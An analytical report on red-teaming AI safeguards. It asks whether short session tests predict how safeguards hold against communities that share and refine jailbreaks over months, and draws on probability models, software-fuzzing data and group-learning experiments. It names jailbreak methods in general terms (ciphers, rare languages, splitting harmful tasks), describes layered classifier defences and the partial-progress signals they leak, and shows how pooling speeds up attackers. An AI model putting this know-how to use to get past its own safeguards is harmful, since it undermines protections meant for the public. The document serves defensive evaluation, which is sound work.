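# Red-teaming AI safeguards against adversaries who share and refine techniques over months

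## What red-team tests measure, and what a collective adversary is

Red-teaming an AI safeguard means attacking it on the developer's behalf, so that the developer can repair the weak points before a hostile user finds them. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as help with growing a pathogen or breaking into a hospital's computers. Usually, a limited group of people, or a program, attacks the model for a short time, and the developer publishes a summary when the model is released. The model's users then include people who spend months attacking the same safeguards, post what they find, improve on one another's tricks and sometimes sell them.

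Decisions to release a model can depend on whether a short red-team exercise predicts how well its safeguards will withstand months of attacks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science of AI risk, that developers' safety frameworks commonly require an analysis of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and that red-teaming often informs this analysis. A test that overstates how well a safeguard works therefore makes release look safer than it is.

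Red-teaming is much older than AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. American planners kept the colours during the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency had red teams attack classified computer systems. The paper argues that red-teaming is "fundamentally a team exercise" and that no amount of testing before deployment can anticipate every problem.

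### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A modern safeguard has several layers. One example is the set of protections on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which the company rates as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it (smaller AI systems that sort text into harmless and suspect), and offline detection of abuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, gives more detail. The model itself should decline a harmful request. If it does not, a fast classifier checks whether the conversation touches on biology or hacking and, if so, passes it to a slower model, which checks the answer against a list of threats and can block it. In higher-risk uses, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and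 can pause the text while another check runs. Users who repeatedly set off alarms may face stricter refusals, lose access to some capabilities, or lose their accounts.

Much of the protection for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is outside the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable explains that when classifiers detect a request about hacking, a weaker model answers instead. Vetted partners can use Fable's underlying model, under the name Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

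Security engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues compare it to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, each of which stops some of what the others let through. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and the misses are unrelated, only one request in a thousand gets past all three. If the same disguises work on every layer, one in ten gets through. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely, but attackers look for inputs that get past every layer, so one in a thousand is an optimistic estimate.

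A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks put the request into cipher, some use a language that was rare in the training data, and some split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. Many current models resist most of the familiar jailbreaks, but people keep finding new ones. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable method that unlocks most harmful requests in a domain. OpenAI reasons that an attacker seeking biological weapons would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, which makes a universal jailbreak more important than a prompt that happens to work once. The company thinks any model built on deep learning probably has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and laborious to find. A test should therefore estimate the evasion cost, which is the time or money an attacker must spend to get past the safeguards.

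### Anatomy of a session test

In a session test, people or programs look for jailbreaks for a limited time, mostly working separately. The testers may be the developer's own staff, contractors, government experts or members of the public working for a bounty. The Fable 5 tests used all of these. Developers tend to do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 states that the company ran most of its evaluations itself.

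OpenAI engaged four private red-teaming organisations for Astra, which had several advantages over ordinary users. They had "grey-box" access, so they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. They knew OpenAI's policies from earlier launches, and they combined human work with automated tools. They gave OpenAI records of their attacks so that it could reproduce and fix what they found. To count, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour and also leave the model competent, since some jailbreaks make a model less capable. OpenAI checked competence in hacking with ExploitBench, a set of tasks in writing attack code. None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met the criteria.

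OpenAI's account of this work omits the total hours testers worked, so readers cannot tell whether a failed search was long or brief. It also does not include whether the four organisations could see one another's findings, which would show whether they ran one joint search or four separate ones.

OpenAI's automated testing of the same system was larger. One measured portion used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only computation by the model under attack. The attacking programs replayed old jailbreaks, varied established ones and searched for new ones, often with access to Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. Unlike the other test, the searches found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI put mitigations in place.

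Published results usually take one of three forms. The most common is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack works. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical automated study, in which a program made hundreds of thousands of attempts on Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful requests. Three judge models voted on each apparent success.

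Time to first break comes closer to measuring how much effort evasion takes. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests leading models, found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours across several model generations, which is real progress, though an expert could still find a jailbreak in an afternoon.

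The remaining form is a count of tester-hours without a find. Suppose finds come at a steady rate and 1,000 tester-hours produce none. At 95 percent confidence, this excludes only rates above about one find per 330 hours. Five hundred hobbyists would match those 1,000 hours by spending two hours each.

Bengio and colleagues note that a red team's failure to identify a risk does not mean the risk is low, because bugs often escape detection, particularly when testers have limited access or resources. They add that results can vary considerably with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools, and that researchers have questioned whether red-teaming gives reproducible results.

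### Why attack success rates mislead

The attack success rate looks the most scientific of these measures, and it has drawn the most thorough criticism. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare rates that measure different things. They hold that two rates are comparable only if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and each study measures its own quantity accurately.

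The first condition fails easily, because studies differ in how many tries they count as one attack. If a request succeeds with probability *p* on a single try, it succeeds at least once in *K* independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A request that works one time in a hundred has a 0.98 probability of working at least once in 392 tries. The number 392 comes from a published study in which researchers counted their own method as successful if the best of 392 responses was harmful, but allowed the rival method only one response. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for the rival, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

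Chouldechova and her co-authors also took 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study and sent them, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model. The original study had reported a success rate of 0.31 with one try per prompt. With 50 tries and a setting that makes the model's answers more varied, the rate was 0.83, close to the 0.88 the original study reported for its best jailbreak. The two teams used different judges, so these figures are not strictly comparable either, but repeating the unaltered prompts was evidently enough to produce much of the success credited to the jailbreaks.

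Measurement can also fail. Some of those 160 prompts contained no forbidden request; one was for tips on using adult dating apps. Judges make mistakes too, and these differ from model to model. In one worked example, two systems each give way to exactly half of all attacks, but a judge that is 80 percent accurate on each system puts their attack success rates at 60 and 46 percent. Such problems may persist because few people study them. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 22 practitioners for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, observe that most research stresses benchmarks and success rates and neglects how people create the test data.

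OpenAI's figures show why a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was built. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of hacking jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. But attacking programs had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, which puts the predecessor at a disadvantage, and the test left out the classifiers that protect the model in use. OpenAI's other jailbreak test accounts better for repeated attempts. It reports results by the attacker's budget, and if the attacker has *n* attempts, the defender passes only by withstanding all of them.

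The critique has an acknowledged limit. Much red-teaming aims to show that a weakness exists, and one working jailbreak does that however many other attempts fail. The critique's most useful idea here is that a success rate holds only under stated conditions, including the attacker's resources and information. A rate measured on isolated testers therefore can't be assumed to hold for adversaries who share techniques.

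### Four features of a collective adversary

A collective adversary is a large number of people who attack the same systems over a long period and can use one another's discoveries. This definition combines four features that can also occur separately: many searchers, reuse of finished discoveries, building on partial discoveries, and long duration. An invented example shows how each feature affects a session test.

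A hypothetical safeguard has three layers, and breaking it requires a different trick for each. A tester who works for 50 hours has a 10% chance of finding any given trick, independently of the others. The developer hires 20 testers, who work separately. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding all three tricks, so there is a 98% chance that no tester breaks the safeguard and the developer reports 1,000 tester-hours without a successful attack.

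If 5,000 outsiders of equal skill also work separately for 50 hours each, five will succeed on average, and the chance that nobody does is below 1 percent. The developer's test fairly measured a single tester's chances, but it needed more tester-hours to reveal an event that is rare for one person and nearly certain to happen at least once in a large population.

They would not correct the error that comes from reuse. On these figures, finding a jailbreak takes about 50,000 tester-hours. If the finder posts it and 10,000 people copy it, the average is five hours per person, but each copier spends only the minutes it takes to read the post and needs none of the finder's skill. A developer who knew exactly how long discovery takes would still greatly overestimate the effort of evasion for almost everyone who uses the jailbreak.

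Testers are much more likely to collect all three tricks if they share each one as they find it, a practice known as pooling. If the original 20 testers pool their finds, the chance that at least one of them finds a given trick is 88 percent, and the chance that the group collects all three is 68 percent. If the same people work the same hours separately, the chance that any one of them finds all three is 2 percent. A developer would need more than 1,100 isolated testers to match the pooled group. This calculation favours the group because it assumes that people recognise a trick as worth sharing even when it achieves nothing alone, and that combining the tricks takes no effort.

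Duration matters even when an attacker works alone. One person who works for 500 hours and remembers every trick has a 28 percent chance of completing the set, while ten isolated testers who work 50 hours each have a 1 percent chance between them. But during a long campaign the developer may also disable a trick before the attacker finds the others in the set, or close the attacker's account, so which side benefits depends on which works faster.

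Real tests are less isolated than the one in this invented example. OpenAI replays old jailbreaks against new models, and its contractors reuse their methods from one launch to the next, so its tests already draw on some accumulated knowledge. The example also can't establish whether real jailbreaks have parts that strangers can find separately and combine.

### The question to be decided

Session tests underestimate a collective adversary if, after release, attackers find a universal jailbreak sooner, or use one with less effort, than the test results implied. The tests could well overestimate it instead. Paid experts may outperform any crowd because they can see which layer stopped them, sometimes read the model's private reasoning, and carry on without fear of a ban. An outsider often learns only that the request failed. A crowd may also contain few people with the necessary skill and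 spend most of its time repeating what others have tried.

Experts have a strong record of finding vulnerabilities. AISI reports that its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. Its testers also broke the safeguards against hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If experts find vulnerabilities first and developers fix them, the crowd faces a harder target than the experts did. But extensive testing does not settle whether safeguards hold. Soon after Fable 5 came out, SecurityWeek reports, Anthropic was disputing a public claim to have jailbroken it.

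It is hard to deny that reuse helps attackers, since copying a technique takes less effort than discovering one, almost by definition. How far copied techniques spread, and how long they work before the developer fixes the flaw, is still uncertain. The benefit of pooling is more contentious. Establishing it requires evidence that people who share unfinished work break safeguards that the same people would not break working separately for the same number of hours, and that this gain outweighs the experts' advantage of seeing more of the target.

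## Mathematical models of discovery by many searchers

Whether pooling techniques matters depends on how searchers find jailbreaks. If each jailbreak is a single lucky find, a crowd is equivalent to many separate searchers, and evaluators can use simple arithmetic to scale a red team's result up to the crowd's size. If a jailbreak is the last of several steps, that calculation can be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

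### What zero finds can prove

Suppose testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate λ per tester-hour. The probability that they find none in *T* tester-hours is e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5 percent when λ*T* reaches about 3. If they find none in *T* tester-hours, the 95 percent upper bound on λ is therefore about 3/*T*. This is called the rule of three. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

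After 1,000 tester-hours without a find, the upper bound is 0.003 finds per hour, so a public that spends 5,000 hours a week attacking the same model could still make up to 15 finds a week. The result is also consistent with a true rate of zero. To lower the bound to one find a year at that level of public effort, a developer would need 780,000 tester-hours without a find, or about 390 people working full time for a year.

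Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs about a model's harm rate. A clean result is weaker evidence when the rates being compared are lower. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, zero harmful answers multiply the odds that the rate is 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent by about 14, but they multiply the odds that it is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent by only 1.3.

Skilled attackers provide better evidence per attempt. If a team would break nine in ten weak systems but only one in ten strong ones, its failure to break a system multiplies by nine the odds that the system is strong. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence when the harm rate is 0.1 percent. Kaur chose these rates for illustration. A developer could learn a real team's rates only by testing it on systems already known to be weak or strong. Without those rates, the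 number of hours a team spends searching is a poor guide to what its failure proves.

The rule of three also assumes that the public searches as the testers did, and that a tester's tenth hour is no more productive than the first. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illicit tasks, counts how many attack strategies it takes to get the first jailbreak in each harmful scenario, which could test the assumption of a constant rate. Scenarios not broken within the budget count as unbroken so far, and the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics, gives the share still unbroken after each strategy. If the rate is constant, each new strategy breaks the same fraction of the remaining scenarios. A rising fraction would suggest that attempts build on one another, and a falling fraction would suggest that the easy scenarios broke first, though the fraction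 could look constant if both happen.

### Jailbreaks that take several steps

Suppose a jailbreak needs four successive steps, each of which takes 40 hours of work on average, and nobody can start a step before completing the one before it. If the time for each step varies as it would under a constant discovery rate, the total time follows a gamma distribution. The probability that one person completes all four steps within *t* hours is

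1 − e^(−*x*) (1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6), where *x* = *t*/40.

A tester with 10 hours has *x* = 0.25, and the formula gives a chance of finishing of about 1 in 7,500. If 100 isolated testers each have 10 hours, the chance that at least one finishes is 1.3 percent.

If the same people share every step as soon as one of them completes it, and never duplicate work, the group behaves like one tester with 1,000 hours. Then *x* = 25, and the chance of failure is about 4 in 100 million. The group needs 160 tester-hours on average to succeed, or about an hour and a half with a hundred people working at once. Isolated testers in ten-hour sessions would need about 75,000 tester-hours per success.

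The table compares this jailbreak with one that takes a single step of 160 hours on average, so that both require the same average amount of work.

| How the 1,000 hours are spent | Chance of a four-step jailbreak | Chance of a one-step jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 100 isolated testers, 10 hours each | 1.3% | 99.8% |
| 50 isolated testers, 20 hours each | 8.4% | 99.8% |
| 10 isolated testers, 100 hours each | 94% | 99.8% |
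| 100 testers who share every step | almost 100% | 99.8% |

Pooling findings does not speed up the first discovery of a one-step jailbreak, because searchers have no partial results to share. A hundred people search at the same combined rate whether or not they talk to one another.

Short sessions are much of the reason tests miss the four-step jailbreak. In the tenth hour, a lone tester completes jailbreaks at a rate of about one per 20,000 hours. A tester who reaches hour 160 without finishing has usually completed two or three steps, and the rate is then about one per 90 hours. Ten-hour sessions never reach those later hours, however many testers take part. Using fewer testers for longer sessions would cost the same and miss much less.

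The rule of three badly underestimates the discovery rate when people share their steps. If they work in isolation for 1,000 hours without a find, the rule puts the rate below 0.003 finds per hour. The same people sharing their steps would average 0.006 finds per hour, twice that limit. More isolated ten-hour sessions would make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

### Where the four-step model could go wrong

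These figures assume that all testers are equally fast, but real testers differ greatly. Suppose five of the hundred complete a step every 4 hours on average and the other 95 every 76 hours, so that the group's total speed is unchanged. The chance that at least one tester succeeds without sharing rises from 1.3 to 75 percent, because each of the five has a fair chance of finishing alone. A small team of experts may therefore reveal most of what a large group sharing its techniques would find.

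Specialisation has the opposite effect. If each tester can do only one of the four steps, and 25 testers can do each step, nobody can finish alone, but the pooled group has an 87 percent chance of finishing within its ten hours. How a team divides its work may also matter. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, which organises bug-hunting as an assembly line rather than a manual craft, presents evidence that a breadth-first approach makes teams more effective.

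Crowds also waste effort because people try the same ideas and fail to read one another's posts. If duplication uses up nine-tenths of the pooled group's time, 100 useful hours remain and the chance of success drops to 24 percent. That is still far better than 1.3 percent, but the group would do worse than ten isolated testers who each worked for 100 hours.

Attackers must also be able to recognise a completed step, which is a harder condition to satisfy. For example, a combination lock with four dials of ten digits can be opened in at most forty tries if each dial clicks when it is right. If the only signal is that the lock opens, strangers guessing at random among the 10,000 combinations would need about 10,000 guesses between them on average. Publishing every failure so that nobody repeats it would only halve that number.

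How easily attackers make progress therefore depends heavily on what a safeguard reveals when it blocks a request. OpenAI's contractors had grey-box access, so they could recognise partial progress that an ordinary user might miss. A developer can hide some signs of progress from outsiders by using a uniform refusal, but not all of them, because a model that answers half a question, or a milder version of it, still shows that the attempt partly worked.

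The best evidence on imperfect sharing comes from software testing. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied fuzzers, programs that feed random inputs to other software to make it crash. Unlike a blackbox fuzzer, a greybox fuzzer builds on partial results by keeping any input that reaches new code and using it as a starting point for further inputs. In preliminary experiments, 32 greybox fuzzers that could not share these starting points were not much better at covering new code than 32 blackbox fuzzers. Greybox fuzzers with a common pool of starting points did far better.

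Unlike people, machines can share instantly and completely, but full sharing may not be necessary. In the four-step model, ten groups of ten people who share only within their group have a combined 94 percent chance of success, the same as ten isolated testers with 100 hours each. A few private chat groups could get most of the benefit of sharing without posting anything publicly.

Patches can undo an attacker's progress. Suppose a small group works 50 hours a week and the developer's patches undo every completed step each weekend. The group has a 3.8 percent chance of finishing in any one week, so it needs about 26 weeks on average, compared with about three if its completed steps were never undone. A crowd that works 5,000 hours a week would almost certainly finish on the first day. Regular patching therefore helps most against small groups, and it has to be very fast to work against a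 crowd.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that a developer who repeatedly tests and repairs a system will eventually close every attack in a finite set if three conditions hold. Each open attack must have at least a fixed chance ε of being discovered in every round, each discovery must lead to an effective repair, and later updates must never undo a repair. With *N* attacks, the probability that any survives *t* rounds is at most *N*(1 − ε)^*t*. For 1,000 attacks and a 1 percent chance of discovery per round, about 990 rounds give 95 percent confidence that none remains.

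These conditions are hard to meet. Majumdar and Chavan note that blocking one prompt may leave its paraphrases working, and that further training can weaken earlier protection. The set of attacks may also grow, for instance when models accept longer conversations. The defender can then block each attack eventually and still have some attack open at every moment, which is all a persistent attacker needs. In their numerical experiments, faster repair could also shorten a compromise without making one less likely.

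### Estimating the types not yet seen

A red team can learn something about the jailbreaks it has missed from how often its finds repeat. The team has probably found most of the jailbreaks its methods can reach if nearly every success is a variant of one already on its list, but not if most successes are new.

Good–Turing estimation divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of successes to estimate the probability that the next success will be of an unseen type. Suppose a team records 50 successful jailbreaks. Four types account for 20, 12, 8 and 5 of them, and five more types appear once each. The estimate is 5/50, or 10 percent, so the team should expect about ten more successes before it finds a new type. If 20 of the 50 successes had each been the only one of its type, the estimate would be 40 percent.

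Alan Turing devised the method with I. J. Good while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. *STADS* (2018), an earlier paper by Böhme, applies it to software testing and extends it to searches that have found no errors. Even without errors, a fuzzer's inputs fall into types, such as the parts of the program they exercise. The estimated chance of meeting a new type gives an upper bound on the risk that an error remains undiscovered within the fuzzer's search space. A red team that has found nothing could try something similar by sorting its failed attempts by how the model and its classifiers responded. If new kinds of response were still appearing in the last week, the search was far from complete.

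Developers who keep checking such an estimate, and stop testing when it looks low enough, will tend to stop when it is too low by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, correct for this with an upper bound that holds no matter when the developer decides to stop. On records of real coding agents, their bound was tighter than one based on Good–Turing. They also let the developer define what counts as a new failure. One of their definitions, which suits red-teaming well, counts a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it.

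Both methods estimate what will happen if testing continues as before. The basic version of Li and colleagues' method assumes that inputs are independent draws from a fixed pattern of use. They extend it to testing on a different mix of tasks, but attackers change their behaviour in response to the defence. If the developer in the example above fixed all nine known types, attackers who did not adapt would lose about 90 percent of their successes. Attackers who adapted would abandon those types, and all their later successes would be of new types. A low estimate can also result from a team whose members think alike. People with other skills or languages would sample from a different population of jailbreaks, and the team's repeated finds reveal little about that population.

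### How discovery rates change over time

Decades of software security data show how fast outsiders find flaws after release. Most of the data concerns faulty code, which differs from a model's learned behaviour, so it is better evidence about the shape of the discovery curve than about the speed of discovery.

Böhme and Falk used more than four years of computing time on nearly 300 programs to study how extra effort affects the discovery of vulnerabilities. By rescaling their data, they calculated that 512 machines would need less than a minute to find the vulnerabilities that one machine found in five hours and forty minutes. But finding each additional vulnerability in the same time required multiplying the number of machines.

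Their explanation is that flaws differ enormously in how easy they are to find. If each flaw is half as likely to turn up as the one before it, doubling the effort uncovers roughly one more. A thousand times as many hours is about ten doublings, so a crowd that puts in that much more time than the red team might find about ten flaws the team missed. The law fails if only one flaw remains or if all flaws are equally easy to find.

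This would reassure a developer who worried about the number of jailbreaks. It is less reassuring when one universal jailbreak is enough, because the chance of finding any particular flaw rises in proportion to effort until discovery becomes likely. The law also describes a fuzzer whose method stays the same, whereas people who exchange techniques improve their method as well as adding hours. Security researchers who commented on the results argued that improving methods matters more than adding machines, and one thought they could cut the resources needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude.

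If discoverers report flaws and developers fix them, the number left should gradually fall. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, looked for this decline in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers gave priority to security. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, of which 87 had been in the code from the start. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The decline was slow. Half of the original flaws that people reported took at least 2.6 years to come to light, and Ozment and Schechter estimated with a statistical model that about a third of all the original flaws were still undiscovered at the end.

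Vulnerability reports do not record how many people were looking, for how long, or how skilled they were, so a fall in reports could mean that searchers lost interest. Rescorla's earlier *Is finding security holes a good idea?* found that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. Ozment and Schechter reply that Rescorla's database often gave the wrong date for a flaw's first appearance. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became more secure with age, though newer code was not necessarily safer. AI companies replace their leading models within months, which leaves far less time for the number of flaws in any one model to fall.

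Discovery can also start slowly. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) compared, for 700 releases of 38 popular software packages, the time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable vulnerability with the time from the first to the second. The first interval was longer, which the paper calls a honeymoon, in 62 percent of releases. The median time to the first vulnerability was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54. Under a constant discovery rate, half of the releases would have a honeymoon by chance and the median ratio would be 1, so the effect is moderate.

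Clark and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to familiarity, because attackers need time to learn a new product. Releases whose first flaw was in new code had a honeymoon ratio almost twice that of releases whose first flaw was inherited. The ease of finding the first flaws doesn't explain the pattern, since easy flaws should turn up soon after release, and 77 percent of the first vulnerabilities also affected earlier versions, where nobody had reported them.

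They suggest three reasons why the second discovery comes faster. Knowledge of one flaw may help people find similar ones, tools built for the first search may make the next one easier, and news of a flaw may attract more attackers. Only the first two involve building on earlier work, and the data cannot distinguish their effects from that of the third. The Register (2006) describes related research that fits an S-shaped curve to monthly vulnerability counts, reasoning that a new product has few users and attackers know little about it. A growing number of users would produce the early part of that curve even if nobody learned from anyone else.

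A red team that works before release tests the model when outsiders know least about it, so the discovery rate it measures may be lower than the rate a few months later. Testers who know the previous model reduce this error, but attackers have the same experience. Clark and colleagues found no honeymoon in about a fifth of cases, because the new version contained a flaw that someone had already disclosed in an older one. OpenAI's practice of replaying old jailbreaks guards against such recurring flaws, but it offers less protection against people who use what they learned from the old model to find something new.

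## Laboratory experiments on groups that build on each other's work

The four-step model assumes that people who can see one another's work will make good use of it. Anthropologists and psychologists have tested this assumption in experiments with virtual fishing nets, knots, jigsaws and paper planes, to learn how societies develop tools that no individual could invent. Their results conflict, largely because the tasks differ in how easily people can combine what they learn from one another.

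### Group size

In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students learned from a video how to make a virtual arrowhead or a more complex virtual fishing net, then drew these tools in a 15-round game. They could see how well other group members had scored and copy one of them. According to Kempe and Mesoudi's summary in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (2014), only the groups of 8 and 16 improved the arrowhead and kept the net from deteriorating.

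Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. A group of sixteen is more likely than a pair to include somebody who can still make the net, even if its members learn nothing from one another. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a person working alone would have a 20 percent chance of still making the net in the last round. If everyone had that chance independently, at least one person would succeed in 36 percent of pairs and 97 percent of groups of sixteen. Derex argues that such an advantage still counts as a benefit of group size. That is fair for a theory about societies, but a red team's manager needs to know whether sharing helps beyond the effect of having more people. The evidence that it does is weak. Individuals in larger groups were more likely to make the net, but the trend was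 not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11).

Kempe and Mesoudi chose a task in which contributions add up easily. They gave 80 students 12 minutes each to work on a 100-piece jigsaw without a picture of the result. The students formed ten chains of four generations. In five chains, each generation was one person, who could see the previous person's unfinished puzzle. In the other five, each generation was three people, who worked separately but could see all three of the previous generation's puzzles. The number of pieces joined rose over the generations only in the chains with three people per generation (*p* = 0.01).

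*Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2014) tested harder skills. Participants learned to draw a symbol with complicated graphics software, or to tie a difficult knot, from either one or five predecessors. With five, the drawings became more complex over the generations and the knot-tying skill was more likely to survive. Kempe and Mesoudi point out that people who could see five predecessors mostly copied the best one. Larger groups may therefore do better because their best member is better, with little combining of ideas.

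The clearest contrary result comes from an experiment in which 543 students built paper planes to fly as far as possible (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*). Some students worked alone and built eight planes each. The others worked in chains of eight generations, with one, two or four students per generation, and each built one plane after looking at every plane from the previous generation. Flight distance rose by 1.38 metres among students working alone and by 1.21 metres in chains with one student per generation. It rose by 0.22 metres with two students per generation and fell by 0.23 metres with four, but neither change was distinguishable from zero.

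In the groups of four, the first generation produced the farthest-flying planes and the widest variety, so the next generation had the best material to work with. But the more planes people studied, the less closely they reproduced any of them. Fay and colleagues suggest that four designs overload working memory, and that mixing features of different planes may also have contributed. They had deliberately prevented people from ignoring the bad planes, whereas a forum where users vote on posts, or simply pass on what works, filters out much of the bad material for its readers. The experiment also measured how well planes flew on average, but a group of attackers may need only one good technique.

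Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, count five experiments from four research groups that found larger groups did better, and two that did not. The type of task may explain much of the split. People can combine two partly finished jigsaws into a more complete one, but combining two plane designs they only partly understand may produce a plane that doesn't fly. Combining jailbreak techniques could resemble either task.

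### When sharing makes a group settle too early

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) showed that people can share too much. They asked 144 students, in 24 groups of six, to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining ingredients three at a time. Certain combinations unlocked new ingredients, which led to better remedies along one of two paths, A and B. After three discoveries on a path, further progress required combining the third ingredient from path A with the third from path B.

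In twelve fully connected groups, all six members saw one another's results after each of 72 trials. In twelve partly connected groups, members worked in pairs for the first 36 trials, then took turns visiting another pair for three trials at a time. Seven of the partly connected groups obtained both key ingredients, and all seven combined them, while none of the fully connected groups obtained both. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in 200 experiments.

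The fully connected groups were ahead at first. Their members usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so everyone was soon on the same path. By then, switching to the other path meant accepting a lower score for a while, and hardly anyone did. On average, these groups stopped improving by trial 35, though the experiment continued. Pairs that could not see each other often took different paths, so they had different discoveries to share when they met. But in three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs had chosen the same path.

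An earlier experiment by Mason and Watts found the opposite, that better-connected groups solved a complex problem more successfully. Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the task. Mason and Watts's participants searched a map and could jump to any point at any time, so a group stuck on a mediocre solution could escape in one move. In the remedy game, the best solutions were out of reach until somebody had made the earlier discoveries, as would be the case for a jailbreak that needs several tricks.

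In these experiments, full sharing worked better early on and worse later, so a crowd's advantage may not come simply from sharing everything with everyone. The length of a red-team test therefore matters, as does the way its members share their work. A red team whose members all post to one channel resembles the fully connected groups, and may settle on the first trick that partly works. Attackers scattered over many forums, languages and private chats are more like the partly connected groups, and perhaps so are several contractors who work apart and then compare notes.

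The lock-in depended on players using scores to decide which remedy to copy. Players could also see exactly how others had made theirs. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, an earlier paper by Derex and Boyd, some players saw the full recipe for another player's artefact and could easily reproduce it. Others saw only part of the recipe and had to work out the rest. The amount of information strongly affected how far groups progressed. A jailbreak posted as text is equivalent to a full recipe. Groups in the same study also produced more complex artefacts than isolated people did in the same time, but each group used several times as many person-hours.

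### Copying and leaps in programming contests

Laboratory tasks last an hour or so and have solutions that the experimenters designed. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) studied a setting closer to a community of attackers. It analysed 47,967 entries to 19 week-long contests that the software company MathWorks held between 1998 and 2012, each with about 120 participants. No one could compute an exact solution to the problems in the time available. Once the organisers had scored an entry, anyone could read its code and reuse it.

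The best entry at the end of a contest scored on average 40 times better than the first. Participants copied heavily, with half of all entries nearly identical to the current leader and fewer than 4 percent consisting mostly of new lines. Only about 6 percent of entries took the lead. Among these, small modifications of earlier code outnumbered radical departures by 16 to 1, but the average radical departure improved the score about eleven times as much. These figures imply that radical departures provided roughly two-fifths of the progress, even though most attempts at them failed, some very badly.

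Participants could combine the group's ideas without reading every entry. Nine entries in ten drew directly on five or fewer earlier entries, a manageable number for one person, unlike the four unfamiliar planes in Fay and colleagues' experiment. But because each leading entry already contained pieces of older ones, successful entries included code originally written by an average of 19 different people. This borrowing also steadily reduced the variety of code, the same narrowing that trapped the fully connected groups in the remedy game. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020) later analyzed such contests in *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* and found that participants who switched flexibly between copying and inventing drove most of the progress.

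The contests had no control group of programmers working in isolation, so they cannot show how much of the fortyfold improvement came from sharing. They also gave every entry an exact public score, which is far more information than an attacker gets from a chatbot's refusal.

### Ordinary people writing jailbreaks

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can get past a model's safeguards without help from a community. They recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT, half of whom rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at five or less out of ten. Each tried to make GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, write a believable fake news story. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked but could not communicate with one another. Half of each skill group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

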